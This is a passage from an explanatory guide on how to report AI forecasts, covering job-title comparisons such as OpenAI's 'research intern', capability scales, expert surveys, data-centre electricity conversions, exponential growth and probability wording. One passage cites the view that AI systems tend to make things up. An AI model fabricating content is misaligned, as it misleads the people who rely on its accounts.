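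Other evidence is closer to what an intern does. Researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one support team had stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown. Agents' success on tasks of different lengths, as rated by an automatic classifier, generally rose between January and July. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have biased the results in either direction.

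Most important for the comparison, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over six months involved at least one human intervention. Suppose agents finish 60 tasks out of 100, and a person has to step in on 35 of those 60. A company could truthfully report a 60% success rate, but only 25 tasks would have needed no help. These tasks also represent a day's work at most, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days.

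Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. This is a good reason to want an outside test, but not a strong reason to think OpenAI hid the weaknesses. OpenAI itself reported the intervention figure and the November results for agents working alone, which were below 50% both for tasks of two to four hours and for tasks of four to eight hours.

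Some staff have also compared agents with people directly. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The respondents know what a human assistant contributes, but the poll is tiny and they work for the company that makes the product. The poll also measured only which helper they would rather have. They could prefer the agent for its speed while still doing the planning and checking that a good engineer would have done for them.

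The same staff credited people with most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. Researchers in post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour) and safety monitoring attributed every core idea they named to humans. Some who worked on pre-training, the earlier stage, said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. An intern who supplied key insights would be unusually good, as would one who could keep several dozen experiments running overnight. Few people would expect such an intern to need help with more than half of the longer tasks.

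### From the hard tasks to the easy ones

A job title works as a description of a person because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Education strengthens the pattern, since nobody gets a doctorate in physics without first learning to read instructions, remember last week's meeting and admit to not knowing something. An employer who sees "PhD in physics" on an application can safely assume that the applicant has these easier skills as well as the harder ones.

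AI systems don't acquire their skills in that order. A model learns from huge quantities of text and from practice on problems with checkable answers, so it may be excellent at graduate physics without the skills a physicist needs to reach that level. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI is already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, in the sense that it can answer quantum physics problems, but that confusion, a lack of initiative and awareness of its situation, and a tendency to make things up hold it back. These faults would make it hard for a physicist to keep even a job that requires much less education, such as receptionist.

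Recent results from AI research show the same unevenness. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an automated system that came up with its own research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper on the results that reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading conference. It also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, although they may need hours or days. Most people would expect anyone who can write a publishable paper to be able to debug the code behind it.

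OpenAI's figures for October vary widely even among the tasks of one profession. Besides the 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves its models, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives agents' success rates as 72% on technical questions, 29% on building environments for training and testing models, and 35% on launching training runs. A manager who had seen an agent monitor runs well might trust it to launch one, but about two in three launches would fail.

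An AI with no particular weakness could still be much worse at a job than at the tasks that make it up. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If a project consists of five such tasks, and AI has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole project right only about 17% of the time unless somebody catches the mistakes.

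Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality. By the same arithmetic, the five-task project would then succeed between 53% and 86% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real mistakes aren't independent and people catch some of them, but it helps explain how AI can do well on most tasks in a study of occupations while failing nearly all freelance projects. It also suggests that performance on whole jobs could improve suddenly even if performance on individual tasks improves smoothly.

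### Scales with defined levels

Several groups have tried to keep the convenient comparison to human levels while stating what each level requires. The OECD, a body of mostly rich countries that advises governments, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. *Levels of AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind (2023), proposed a series of steps to replace arguments about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would typically need.

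| Scale | Levels | Criterion | Early ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | 1 to 5 on each of nine abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving and manipulation | Level 5 means human ability in that area | Systems of late 2024: level 2 or 3 on each |
| Levels of AGI | 0 to 5, rated separately for narrow and general systems | Level 2 means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 the 90th, level 4 the 99th; a level 5 system outperforms everyone | ChatGPT in 2023: level 1, "emerging" |
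| Definition of AGI | 0% to 100%, with ten abilities worth 10 points each | 100% means a well-educated adult | GPT-4: 27%; GPT-5: 57% |
| AISI cyber levels | Several, including apprentice and expert | Expert tasks typically need more than ten years' experience | Late 2025: about half of apprentice tasks, and a first success at expert level |

The OECD's scale is the most useful for describing uneven abilities because it rates each ability separately, with no overall score. A civil servant can see that a system is better at language than at social interaction and compare this with what a job requires. But several abilities, including social interaction, had few good tests, so the ratings depend heavily on expert judgment. The ratings also describe systems that are now two years old.

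DeepMind's levels are easy to remember but hard to apply. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, but the paper doesn't list those tasks or provide a benchmark. A system can also be "competent" in general while failing at something essential, because it only has to perform well on most tasks. The choice of comparison group matters too, since the median skilled adult is much better at translating Finnish than the median adult. The paper does rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, so a high capability rating doesn't automatically mean that a system should work alone.

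Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design tests, and adapted those tests for AI. This makes their score easier to check than DeepMind's levels, but critics can reasonably question giving each ability a tenth of the total. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A well-educated adult with that score would have severe amnesia and couldn't hold most jobs, yet GPT-5's total of 57% sounds like a person a little over halfway through their education. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a crippling weakness, so anyone who quotes the total should also quote the lowest score.

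AISI's levels come closest to an ordinary job comparison, but they're narrower than their names suggest. An "expert-level" result means that a model completed a task that would normally require an expert. It doesn't mean the model has the other skills a security professional learns in ten years, such as knowing when to leave a fragile system alone.

None of the four specifies how much work people have handed over to AI. Anthropic measures this on a scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development is at level 3 or above, and that Claude "leads" 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February.

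"Leads" is itself a job comparison, and it seems to have misled even specialists. In their report's summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. They acknowledge later in the report that people still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. An AI can lead a piece of work in Anthropic's sense without having the authority of a human team leader.

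### All tasks, or all occupations?

Asking forecasters about jobs instead of tasks can change their forecasts by half a century. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

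Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. The researchers' answers go strongly the other way. These are the years by which they gave a 50% chance:

| Survey taken in | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
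| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian report on them, notes that the researchers can't fully explain the difference, though the definitions and the way the questions lead up to them probably contribute. People asked about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may remind them of the awkward parts of those jobs. People asked about "every task" may be thinking of the tasks AI is already good at. The two groups are unlikely to have simply held different views about AI, because the survey assigns its question variants at random (Grace, *FAQ*, 2025).

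In the new survey, both dates were earlier and the gap between them was 13 years smaller, but the inconsistency remained. The data were collected in December 2024 and were already old when published. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded, and the authors think that researchers at the leading AI companies were underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

News reports usually give only the earlier date. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is a typical headline for the 2023 survey. The same survey would have equally supported "AI experts don't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2116". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the task dates have been reported far more widely than the occupation dates, and combines both sets of answers into a single estimate. This prevents a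 writer from choosing the more exciting date, but it averages two answers that can't both be right. For a general reader, it's better to give both dates and explain that they differ because of how the questions were worded.

Both questions are about what machines could do, which is different from what employers will use them for. Astral Codex Ten separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the second follows within ten years of the first. A reader deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether a forecast means "AI will be able to do your job by 2034" or "AI will do your job by 2034."

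### Checking a job comparison

A writer can check a job comparison by asking which of the job's tasks the AI does, how reliably, with how much supervision and at what cost. OpenAI's research intern is a good example to check because the company has published a fair amount of data.

| Question | Answer for the research intern |
|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Well-defined AI research tasks, including some of a few days; people still set the priorities |
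| How reliably? | In October, 46% alone on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight |
| With how much supervision? | Human direction throughout; in the six months before September, intervention in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks |
| At what cost? | For the median researcher in October, $2,400 a day at list prices |

A job title such as "intern" is least informative about cost. An intern paid $50 an hour costs $400 for an eight-hour day, a sixth of what the median researcher's agents would cost an outside customer. OpenAI pays less than the list price for its own models, and its researchers often run several agents at once, so these figures don't show that an agent is worse value than an intern.

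OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they began to delegate more of the work that agents do well, the success rates would have risen even without any improvement in the models.

The eight-hour forecast covers self-contained software tasks that take a person eight hours or more, at 80% reliability. METR's tests let the AI work without human help, but the panel didn't have to estimate how much checking an employer would need to do or what the AI would cost. Calling the AI "as good as a junior programmer" therefore implies something about checking and cost that the forecast doesn't. A writer who still wants to mention a programmer could say that, according to the median expert, there is an even chance that by 2030 an AI will succeed four times in five on clearly specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person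 at least a day. A junior programmer might be given some of those tasks, along with plenty of work that the forecast doesn't cover.

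## Making large quantities and growth rates understandable

Job titles are misleading comparisons because they add claims that aren't in the forecast. A correct unit conversion adds no claims, so the main question is whether it helps the reader. Experiments suggest that conversions usually help with large amounts, such as the electricity that data centres will use. Growth rates are harder to explain because people misjudge them even when they understand every number in the sentence.

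### Experiments on re-expressed numbers

*Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested "perspectives", short sentences that restate a number from a news story as a ratio, a rank or a different unit, in three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people. Online workers wrote the perspectives for a wide range of numbers. Readers who saw them were better at remembering numbers they had read, estimating ones they hadn't, and noticing altered figures. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) puts the improvement in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15%.

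The benefit also seems to last. In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) ran experiments with over 1,000 people on sentences such as "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas" and found that the improvement persisted for six weeks. They tested several methods of choosing the reference object, and each reduced errors compared with giving no comparison.

Hullman and colleagues tested which comparisons help people estimate measurements. They asked 120 online workers to use a slider to estimate the weight, height, length or volume of products such as a grand piano. In each trial, the workers saw no comparison, familiar objects about as big as their current guess, or multiples of a familiar object. The average error was 35% with no comparison, 28.5% with similar-sized objects and 34.7% with multiples. After adjusting for repeated answers from each person,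 the researchers estimated that similar-sized objects cut the error by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 12), while multiples made no reliable difference. The multiple changed whenever the slider moved, which may have made it tiring to use, so the result is only weak evidence against using a fixed multiple in a printed sentence.

In a second study, Hullman and colleagues asked 31 workers how much the content of a news article helped them understand the size of a measurement. The average rating, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 3.6 without a comparison, 4.5 with multiples and 5.1 with similar-sized objects, though the difference between the two kinds of comparison wasn't reliable. Readers evidently liked multiples, even though they hadn't improved anyone's estimates in the first study. An editor who asks colleagues whether a comparison is helpful will therefore learn whether they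 like it, but may not learn much about whether they understand the number.

The same caution applies to *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023), which gave 62 people New York Times sentences containing dollar amounts and asked which of three comparisons, if any, they would add to help readers. The first used a fixed rule that divided the amount by the US population. The second used an object that online workers had proposed, and the third came from software that looked for something related to the sentence's topic. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, the options were about 30 cents per American, the price of a high-end private jet, and 0.01% of the military budget.

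People chose the per-person figure 24% of the time, the topic-matched comparison 24%, and the workers' object 17%, and they added nothing 35% of the time. Simple division did as well as a system with more than 4,000 reference objects, and people chose it more often as the amounts grew from millions to trillions. The study measured only what people would print, but Cao and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which per-person figures improved people's understanding of large government sums. Those experiments give the rule some support on understanding, which matters more than preference.

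### Choosing the object, the multiple and the number of digits

The best-supported rule for choosing a comparison is that it should be familiar. In *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, Chaganty and Liang (2016) built software that combined everyday facts into descriptions of quantities. One description compared the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's transfer fee to the cost of employing everyone in Texas over a lunch break. They then tried to predict which descriptions readers would call useful. Predictions based only on how close the comparison was in size scored 52 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, while those based only on which facts it contained, a stand-in for familiarity, scored 66.

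A comparison to a familiar object helps only if readers know the relevant fact about it. Everybody has heard of Japan, but few people know how much electricity it uses. The quantity also has to be fairly constant from one example to the next. The price of a car varies too much, since a small saloon may cost $15,000 and a luxury model over $100,000. Cao and colleagues rejected most of their candidates after similar checks. Of 145 objects that workers suggested for dollar amounts, 71 were familiar and helpful enough, and only 34 of those were also accurate.

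A comparison is safest when the familiar object is about the same size as the quantity being explained, because the reader doesn't have to multiply. Chaganty and Liang recommend staying within a factor of ten. Goldstein (2018), writing about his work with Riederer and Hofman, observes that "roughly the population of California" seems better than "roughly 10 times the population of Oklahoma", though the two are about equally accurate. Within a modest range, the exact multiple may not matter much. When Cao and colleagues added the multiple to their model of which comparisons people find helpful, the predictions barely improved.

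The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons work better when they fit the context. Chaganty and Liang found that a similar topic, as measured by their software, didn't improve the choice of comparison, mainly because many of the candidate comparisons were obscure. Cao and colleagues found that people preferred related comparisons, but the effect was weak. In a follow-up, 25% of the reasons people gave for their choices were about context and 24% were about familiarity. When two objects are equally familiar, a writer should choose the one related to the subject, but shouldn't replace a familiar object with a relevant one that readers don't know.

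Rounding numbers can make them much easier to remember and use. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave 1,047 people three short news stories, each with two important numbers. One group read precise figures such as 41,282, and the other read rounded ones such as 40,000. Both groups then had to recall the numbers, and an answer counted as correct if it came within 10% of the precise figure, which the second group had never seen. The group that read precise figures got 49% of answers right, compared with 68% for the group that read rounded ones. When people had to calculate something from memory, such as the percentage of applicants who got a place, the groups got 27% and 60% right.

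Nguyen and colleagues rounded to a single digit, using only numbers that this changed by less than 10%. Writers can't always do that, since rounding 1.4 to 1 changes it by more than 10%. In a separate survey, about 80% of people were happy with two or three digits, so that is a sensible default for a forecast.

### A forecast that converts exactly

In the central scenario of the International Energy Agency's April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the world's data centres use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. Because 945 terawatt-hours is hard to picture, the agency added that it is slightly more electricity than Japan uses today.

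A writer could also restate the 945 terawatt-hours in several other ways:

| Restatement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly more than Japan uses today | No multiplication | Few readers know how much Japan uses |
| 2.3 times what data centres used in 2024 | Shows the change | Doesn't show whether the starting amount was large |
| Just under 3% of the world's electricity | Shows the share | Can make a large amount sound trivial |
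| About 110 kilowatt-hours a year for each person on Earth | Easy to set beside a household bill | Hides how concentrated the data centres are in a few countries |
| The output of about 108 large nuclear reactors running without a break | Suggests how much somebody would have to build | Too large a multiple, and wrongly suggests that the supply will be nuclear |

"As much as Japan" and "under 3% of the world's electricity" describe the same amount, but the first sounds alarming and the second doesn't. An accurate comparison therefore isn't necessarily neutral. A writer with room for two comparisons should include both the country and the share, so that readers get some idea of the amount and its importance.

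A comparison can mislead even when the conversion is correct. "By 2030, data centres will use as much electricity as Japan" presents a scenario as a fact, though the IEA's scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. Starting the sentence with "In the IEA's central scenario" fixes this. The sentence should also say "as Japan uses today", since Japan's consumption may change by 2030.

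### Why a capability score is different

A data centre's electricity use can be compared with a country's because both are measured in equal units that add up. Two data centres that use one terawatt-hour each use two together. Benchmark scores don't measure capability in equal units. An AI that solves 80% of a set of problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 40%, but the extra problems may be much harder, so nobody can tell from the scores how much more capable it is. There is also no familiar object with a known amount of capability to compare it with.

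*Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) compared differences instead of amounts. It explained a treatment's effect by comparing it with familiar ones, such as the difference in height between people of different ages. These comparisons reduced misunderstandings and could help as much as precise statistics. They work because researchers can measure both the treatment's effect and the height difference against the variation between individuals. Doing the same for an AI benchmark would require scores from a large group of people who had taken the same test, which most benchmarks don't have.

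METR's time horizon is a partial exception, because one length of time can be five times another. But the ratio applies only to the length of the tasks, so "twice as good" was a misreading.

### Why people underestimate exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Suppose an AI's time horizon goes from 1.5 to 3 hours in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another 1.5 hours every four months will predict a horizon of 7.5 hours after another year. If it instead keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 24 hours, more than three times as long.

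People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which researchers call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria described it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one of their tasks, a pollution index had risen year by year from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and people had to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is around 22,000. In tasks like this, it wasn't unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. People also guessed far too low from graphs, and the error was larger for faster growth. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

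Lammers, Crusius and Gast had more success with instructions in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In three studies in the United States in late March 2020, people tended to think of the growth as a straight line, and telling them how to avoid this mistake raised their estimates. Such instructions can work, then, at least for a process that readers follow in the news every day. Most readers don't follow AI benchmarks that closely, so a writer who can do the multiplication for them shouldn't rely on instructions.

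### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

Writers can express the same growth rate as a percentage, a doubling time or a yearly multiple. For example, a quantity that doubles every four months grows by about 19% a month and becomes eight times as large in a year. Readers treat these descriptions differently, even though they are mathematically equivalent.

Participants in Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) considered a scenario in which a country has roughly 1,000 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and measures such as distancing would reduce the growth to 9%. Some participants read these percentages, while others read the equivalent doubling times of three days and eight days. The researchers also asked some participants to estimate how many cases the measures would prevent in 30 days, and others to estimate how much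 time the measures would gain.

Without the measures, there would be ten doublings in 30 days and about a million cases. With them, there would be fewer than four doublings and about 13,000 cases, so the measures would prevent almost all of the million. Most people asked to estimate cases gave answers that were far too low. Giving them doubling times reduced the error but didn't remove it. When the question was about time, the median answer was correct. The measures would postpone the millionth case from day 30 to day 80, and a reader can work out the 50-day gain without doubling a number ten times.

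For AI forecasts, this suggests giving a doubling time instead of a percentage, then working out when the trend would reach a level that matters to the reader. The same approach could explain the effect of a policy meant to slow AI down. If the horizon is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would delay the eight-hour mark by about five and a half months, which an official can compare with the time it takes to pass a law. The pandemic participants were told how fast the disease would spread, but nobody knows whether an AI trend will continue, so an exact date should be presented as conditional on the trend continuing.

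### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a linear chart, equal distances up the side stand for equal amounts, and exponential growth appears as a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from four to eight, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues used a logarithmic axis for their main chart of time horizons because their tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours.

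Many readers can't use a logarithmic chart. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed Americans the same figures for coronavirus deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart correctly answered a basic question comparing different weeks, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. On a logarithmic chart, a large recent increase can look smaller than a small early one.

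Logarithmic charts can still be better for looking ahead, because they show exponential growth as a straight line, which people find easier to extend than a curve. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in plots of scattered points. People extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic scale reduced the underestimate, as did a smooth curve in place of scattered points. However, people still have trouble reading amounts off a logarithmic axis because its steps aren't equal.

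Choosing a linear or logarithmic scale may not affect readers' opinions much. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi et al., 2020) found that the choice made no difference to Canadians' support for confinement during the pandemic. For general readers, a linear chart with a few labelled values is safer. A logarithmic chart better shows whether growth has sped up or slowed down, but its caption should explain that each step up the side is a doubling.

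### From three hours to eight

The eight-hour forecast can now be set beside the trend. On 8 May 2026 METR's best 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The number of doublings from there to eight hours is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{8}{3.1}\right) \approx 1.37$$

Multiplying 1.37 by the doubling time gives the wait. Published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Eight hours at 80% success |
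|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024, fitted to 50% horizons | Early September 2026 |
| About four months | The UK AI Security Institute's estimate in May 2026, for METR's 80% horizons | Late October 2026 |
| 196 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for the whole period since 2019, fitted to 50% horizons | End of January 2027 |

Only the middle rate describes the kind of horizon in the forecast. Using the other two assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, which METR has found to be roughly true so far.

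The projected date also depends on the starting value. At 196 days per doubling, the 1.5-hour horizon METR reported in April would have reached eight hours in August 2027, so a single new model made the date about six months earlier. If the true horizon in May was half the estimate, every date becomes later by one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate and six and a half at the slowest. So a date such as "7 September" is much too precise to print.

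By the time METR published its broader assessment on 20 November 2026, the first two dates had passed. The tasks METR was using in May couldn't have shown reliably whether AI had met them, because an 80% horizon of eight hours would mean a 50% horizon far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The November update added longer tasks, but the news reports that GPT-6 Astra finished a week's work don't include a success rate. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be between about seven and ten hours at the ratio in Kwa and colleagues' paper, but less than four at the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5. AI could have already passed the eight-hour mark or still be a doubling away, and a writer needs METR's own 80% figure to say which.

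### Reporting a trend beside the experts' date

All three trend dates are years earlier than the median expert's forecast of 2030. A writer could easily report only the trend or only the expert forecast, and either version would look well sourced.

The survey answers also show how much each group expects growth to slow after 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would then mean doubling only every two and a half to three years, roughly. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight in 2028, which means doubling every 10 to 20 months. For the public, the doubling time after 2026 is more than seven years.

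These calculations treat each group as one person with a smooth curve in mind, but the median forecasts for the two questions may come from different people. A late median also doesn't necessarily mean slow growth. Suppose a forecaster sees a 45% chance that the trend continues and reaches eight hours by early 2027, and a 55% chance that it stalls for several years. Her median date falls after the stall, even though she thinks the fast path is almost as likely. Exponential growth bias could also explain part of the gap, since experience didn't prevent it in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether forecasters are biased or have a good reason to expect a slowdown.

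Averaging the two would be worse than choosing one. The midpoint between early 2027 and 2030 is a date that neither the trend nor the median expert supports, and it hides the question of whether growth will slow. It's better to give both dates in one passage, together with what each depends on:

In a survey in spring 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. Extending the rates of progress measured up to then gives a date between about September 2026 and January 2027. The experts' date allows for a slowdown, which the extended trend does not, and some experts may also have underestimated how quickly repeated doubling adds up.

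## Stating probability in words, numbers or ranges

"An even chance" is hard to misread, but most probabilities in AI forecasts aren't 50%. Writers who don't like to print "23%" often use a verbal probability instead, which is a word such as "unlikely" that stands in for a number. Readers then have to guess the number, usually without realizing it. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades, first by defining each word and later by printing numbers beside the words.

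### From "serious possibility" to a table of odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official and his staff had assumed. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

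The phrase "serious possibility" doesn't seem to have become any clearer. A CIA table compares the odds that analysts and policy officers attach to common expressions. Only 49% of the analysts and 55% of the policy officers agreed to within ten percentage points on "serious possibility", compared with about 80% of each group on "unlikely".

Such misunderstandings can affect major decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes one that occurred before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

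Kent's solution was a table with five levels, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and insisted that writers never strengthen it with an adjective, as in "serious possibility". Colleagues he called "poets" thought this gave language false precision, and he never got the table printed in every estimate. According to a later CIA review of the book *War and Chance*, estimates now routinely include such a table.

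### What readers make of a fixed scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar table, which defines seven terms, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends.

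In one study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the verbal probability terms, while a second could also open the IPCC's table defining those terms at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each term. One of them saw the IPCC's own ranges and the other saw narrower ones.

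| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the sentence, the typical reader gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely". Readers also differed widely, and a quarter put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the table helped only slightly. Among the volunteers who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who saw only the words. Printing the range in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%.

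The results for the two "unlikely" terms may exaggerate the problem, because some readers were probably confused by double negatives. The researchers rewrote some of the IPCC's sentences to get equal numbers of each term, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives. One began "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming".

A much larger study found the same pattern, though. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A news report from Fordham University, where Budescu works, adds that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that printing the ranges doubled the rate of correct answers for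 the most extreme terms.

Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told them that some people may have let their own views about the climate influence their answers, although the researchers had asked only what the IPCC meant. AI forecasts could easily have the same problem, since someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may assume that a forecaster who writes "likely" isn't very sure.

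The IPCC's definitions cause part of the problem, because they don't match ordinary usage. Budescu and others set new limits for four probability terms based on how Americans use them, then tested those limits on answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of the answers fell within the new limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

Readers notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw a narrow range for "very likely" gave lowest and highest values 11 points apart, compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's range. Budescu therefore recommends printing a range beside every term and narrowing it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)".

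### How much accuracy words lose

Fixed terms also lose information, even if readers understand them perfectly. On the current US intelligence scale, a forecaster who gives an event a 57% chance and one who gives it a 78% chance would both call it "likely".

Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. The forecasters had all given percentages. The researchers rounded each one to the middle of the category that a verbal scale would have put it in, and checked how much less accurate it became. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

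$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

The table shows how much the score rose on average after rounding forecasts to the seven categories of the US scale, to three levels (such as low, moderate and high), or to two levels, which is roughly the precision that phrases like "we believe" convey.

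| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
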